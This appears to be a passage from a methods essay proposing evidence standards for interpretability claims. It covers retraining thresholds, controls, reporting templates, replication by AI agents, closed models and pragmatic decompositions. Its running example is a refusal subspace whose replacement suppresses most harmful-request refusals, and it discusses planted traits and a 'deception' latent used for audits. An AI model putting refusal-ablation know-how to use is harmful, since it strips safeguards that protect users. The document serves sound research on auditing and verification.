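*At layer 14 of this model, a subspace of at most five dimensions contributes to the refusal of harmful requests. Replacing its contents prevented at least half of these refusals in 114 of 120 planned analyses. It has little effect on refusals for other reasons, and no single latent reliably accounts for it.*

Lee and colleagues cite a similar published study, in which a refusal feature identified from chat-formatted text failed to generalise to web text. The invented researcher should therefore also say that the tests used only chat prompts. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) repeats 102 tests of a language model on a second dataset. One finding, about how the model treats line breaks, did not replicate, and the paper now describes it as specific to the first dataset.

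The report should show which results came from planned tests. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a useful table that gives the status and outcome of every analysis. It separates preregistered tests from exploratory analyses, pilot runs, and later analyses whose decision rule the researchers wrote before seeing the result. In one preregistered test, the gain was 6.4 points and the threshold was 8.25, and the table labels the outcome "unclear". In the invented study, the failed prediction about the weather would appear in the same table as the successful one.

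### Thresholds and tiers

Any threshold is partly a convention, but one can calculate what it implies. If a latent recurs in a share q of trainings, it will appear in all of n retrainings with probability qⁿ. Five matches out of five therefore rule out a recurrence rate below 55% at the usual 5% level (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate below 80% takes 14 matches in a row, and 90% takes 29. Five retrainings is a sensible minimum for a published claim because five matches would show that the latent recurs in more than half of trainings. A single match is compatible with a recurrence rate as low as 5%.

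The proposed standard requires at least 80% of the planned specifications to support the claim, or 95% for safety decisions. These are the loosest and strictest levels in Mahale's criterion for filing evidence with a regulator. Two analysts who each picked a specification at random would reach the same verdict 68% of the time at the 80% level (0.8² + 0.2²) and 90% of the time at the 95% level. The percentages describe only the chosen grid. Mahale computes no p-values across specifications because they are a designed set, not an independent sample. The 120 results in the example aren't independent either, since they come from only 15 dictionaries.

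The same arithmetic sets the number of positive controls. An auditor who wants to show that a procedure detects at least 90% of planted traits needs 29 successes in a row. If a model had a 50% chance of containing such a trait and this procedure, with no false alarms, finds nothing, that chance falls to 9%. Eight successes out of ten, as in the example, are compatible with detection rates from 44% to 97%. That is enough to support a positive finding, but not to conclude with confidence from a failed search that the trait is absent. The planted traits should also come from several training methods, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend.

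| Requirement | Exploratory work | Published claim | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Kind of claim, labelled as exploratory | Kind, level of detail, size and fallback | The same, plus the decision it supports and what would reverse it |
| Settings | A list of what the researcher tried | A dated plan | A plan set by someone with no stake in the result |
| Retrainings | One | Five, with the claim holding in all | 14, with the claim holding in all |
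| Second instrument | Optional | One with a different main assumption | One or more, run by a separate team |
| Negative control | One | 20 randomised runs | 100 randomised runs |
| Positive control | Optional | At least one | 29 planted cases with no misses |
| Baseline | Random directions | Random directions and a cheap method | The same, on prompts the developer has not seen |
| New prediction | Optional | One that could fail | Several, chosen by the separate team |
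| Supporting specifications | No minimum | 80% | 95% |

The numbers of randomised runs follow from the p-value formula given earlier. If the evidence for a claim about presence comes from a probe, the researcher doesn't need to retrain a dictionary but should retrain the probe on new samples of labelled text. For a claim about an algorithm, the new prediction matters most.

The exploratory tier has few requirements because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. A researcher who finds a strange latent while browsing a dictionary should be able to report it the same day. The only strict requirement is to label the observation as exploratory, so that nobody later cites it as an established fact about the model.

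### A reporting template

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence with the model, layer, type of input and size of effect |
| Kind | Presence, unit, location, causal role, algorithm or difference |
| Fallback | The coarser claim to test if the first one fails |
| Tier | Exploratory, published or safety, and any decision that depends on the claim |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the evidence to support the claim, and what would count against each assumption |
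| Instruments | Architecture, loss, training data and seeds, and which assumptions the instruments share |
| Settings | Every option, who chose it and when, and which settings stayed fixed |
| Retrainings | Number, matching rule and matches, with counts of duplicate and inactive latents |
| Controls | What the researcher randomised or planted, and every result |
| Baseline | The cheap method, and the size of the change that each method made |
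| New predictions | The prediction, its date, the rival account it tests and the outcome |
| Spread | Specifications planned, completed and discarded, with the median, the range and the results for each option |
| Status | Preregistered, rule written before the result, exploratory or pilot, for each analysis |
| Changes | Every departure from the plan, and whether it came before or after the result |
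| Materials | Code, weights, dictionaries and prompts, and anything outsiders cannot obtain |
| Final claim | The wording that survived, and each part that the researcher withdrew |

### Cost

The cost of meeting this standard depends on the size of the model. Training 15 dictionaries on a small model would cost $300 if each took ten hours on one H100, a common data-centre GPU, at $2 per hour. On a large model, training even one extra dictionary can be expensive. Researchers can limit the cost by running the cheapest tests first. In the example, two retrainings without a matching latent would have been enough to reject the single-latent claim before anyone planted refusals in ten models.

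AI agents are also reducing the labour involved. Bai and colleagues' human experts took 2.2 hours on average to evaluate each study. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used agents to rerun ten published management studies under other defensible choices, at a median of $56 per paper and in no more than five hours per study. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a similar idea to 4,452 replication packages and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Most interpretability experiments need more computing than these studies, but agents should similarly reduce the labour of writing and debugging the analysis.

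Agents can already attempt to replicate mechanistic claims. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent system the main claims of 16 interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and the system designed and ran its own tests. Human experts scored the reliability of its work between 83% and 92% on four dimensions, including experimental design and data use, but its average on safety topics was only 67.4%. These scores measure how well the system carried out the tests, not how many claims were true. An agent designing its own experiment may choose a different instrument from the original researchers. If it does, its agreement with them is more informative than a rerun of their code.

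Other results are less encouraging. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers. The best success rate was 41% on papers that came with code, data and trained weights, and 15% on papers without code. The two groups contained different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole gap. Computing budgets were rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of theirs. None of the agents ran on a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best current systems would probably do better. Training also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026), a fairly small agent trained to replicate papers beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen.

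A failed attempt by an agent is therefore weak evidence against a claim. Different attempts can also disagree. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes an event where 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from one conference. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 papers examined. The agent is another instrument, and teams that use the same agent may share its mistakes.

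Replication also needs to be worth a researcher's time. Lan and colleagues point out that checking other people's work brings little prestige. *MLRC 2026* improved the incentive by making reproducibility an official track at NeurIPS, a leading conference. The track accepts replications whether or not they confirm the original result.

### Closed models and private dictionaries

Outsiders cannot retrain a dictionary on a model whose activations they cannot see. Song and colleagues suggest that when a company trains dictionaries on private data, consistency between runs can make explanations more credible. Such consistency would help to rule out accidents of a single run, but outsiders would have to trust the company's report of it.

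It would be better if an outside group set the grid and the new predictions, and the developer ran the tests and returned every result. The outside group could include planted cases that the developer's interpretability team does not know about. If the developer cannot share the dictionary, it could release the activations of the relevant latents on an agreed set of prompts. Others could then check the descriptions, but not the effects of interventions.

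Replicating a closed-model result on an open model is useful but supports a different claim. Evidence that several open models refuse harmful requests through a small subspace makes it more likely that a closed model does too, but does not establish that a particular latent in the closed model has that role. If nobody outside the company can run the tests, the result can still be worth publishing with that limit stated. It should not count as meeting the requirements for a safety decision, which include tests by a separate team.

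### Rules that harden too early

Interpretability changes quickly, so a rule written for sparse autoencoders could soon be irrelevant. A checklist can also give a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu expect some researchers to fill disclosure sections with standard phrases, and want reviewers to distinguish these from testable assumptions. Lan and colleagues recommend minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise, and say that passing them should never be the final test of a study's quality.

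The questions in the proposed standard should change less than its numerical thresholds, which should be revised as evidence accumulates. Even if dictionaries go out of use, researchers will still need to know whether a result holds after retraining and whether a method with different assumptions gives the same result. One way to test the thresholds is to apply the whole standard to models with planted mechanisms and count how many true claims it rejects and how many false ones it accepts. Until someone does this, nobody knows the standard's error rates, and journals would be unwise to reject papers solely for missing a threshold.

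A stricter rule can also encourage vaguer claims, such as "some subspace affects refusal", which would pass every stability test. The random control with the same number of dimensions is meant to prevent this, as is the requirement that the claim make a falsifiable prediction.

### Useful decompositions

Paulo and Belrose suggested treating a dictionary as one useful decomposition among many, without assuming that its latents are the units the model itself uses. On this view, it hardly matters that latent 4,102 is missing from two of five retrainings, as long as it helps someone control refusals.

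This position is reasonable, and it calls for a different claim. A researcher who says only that changing this latent reduces refusals does not need to look for the same latent in other dictionaries. The relevant tests are whether the change works on new prompts, damages other abilities, and does better than a simpler method. Lan and colleagues similarly argue that researchers have to define what working well means before saying that steering works. In the invented example, the latents would fail the comparison with the difference of means, so they would not be the most useful tool for that purpose either.

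Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, because researchers can reuse descriptions instead of starting again with each dictionary. That is a good reason to measure stability, but how much stability matters depends on the task. Someone who uses a dictionary once to look for mislabelled data can check each suggestion by reading the examples. An auditor who decides that a model is safe because its "deception" latent stayed inactive needs the strictest tier, because the auditor is relying on that latent to detect deception in cases nobody has labelled.
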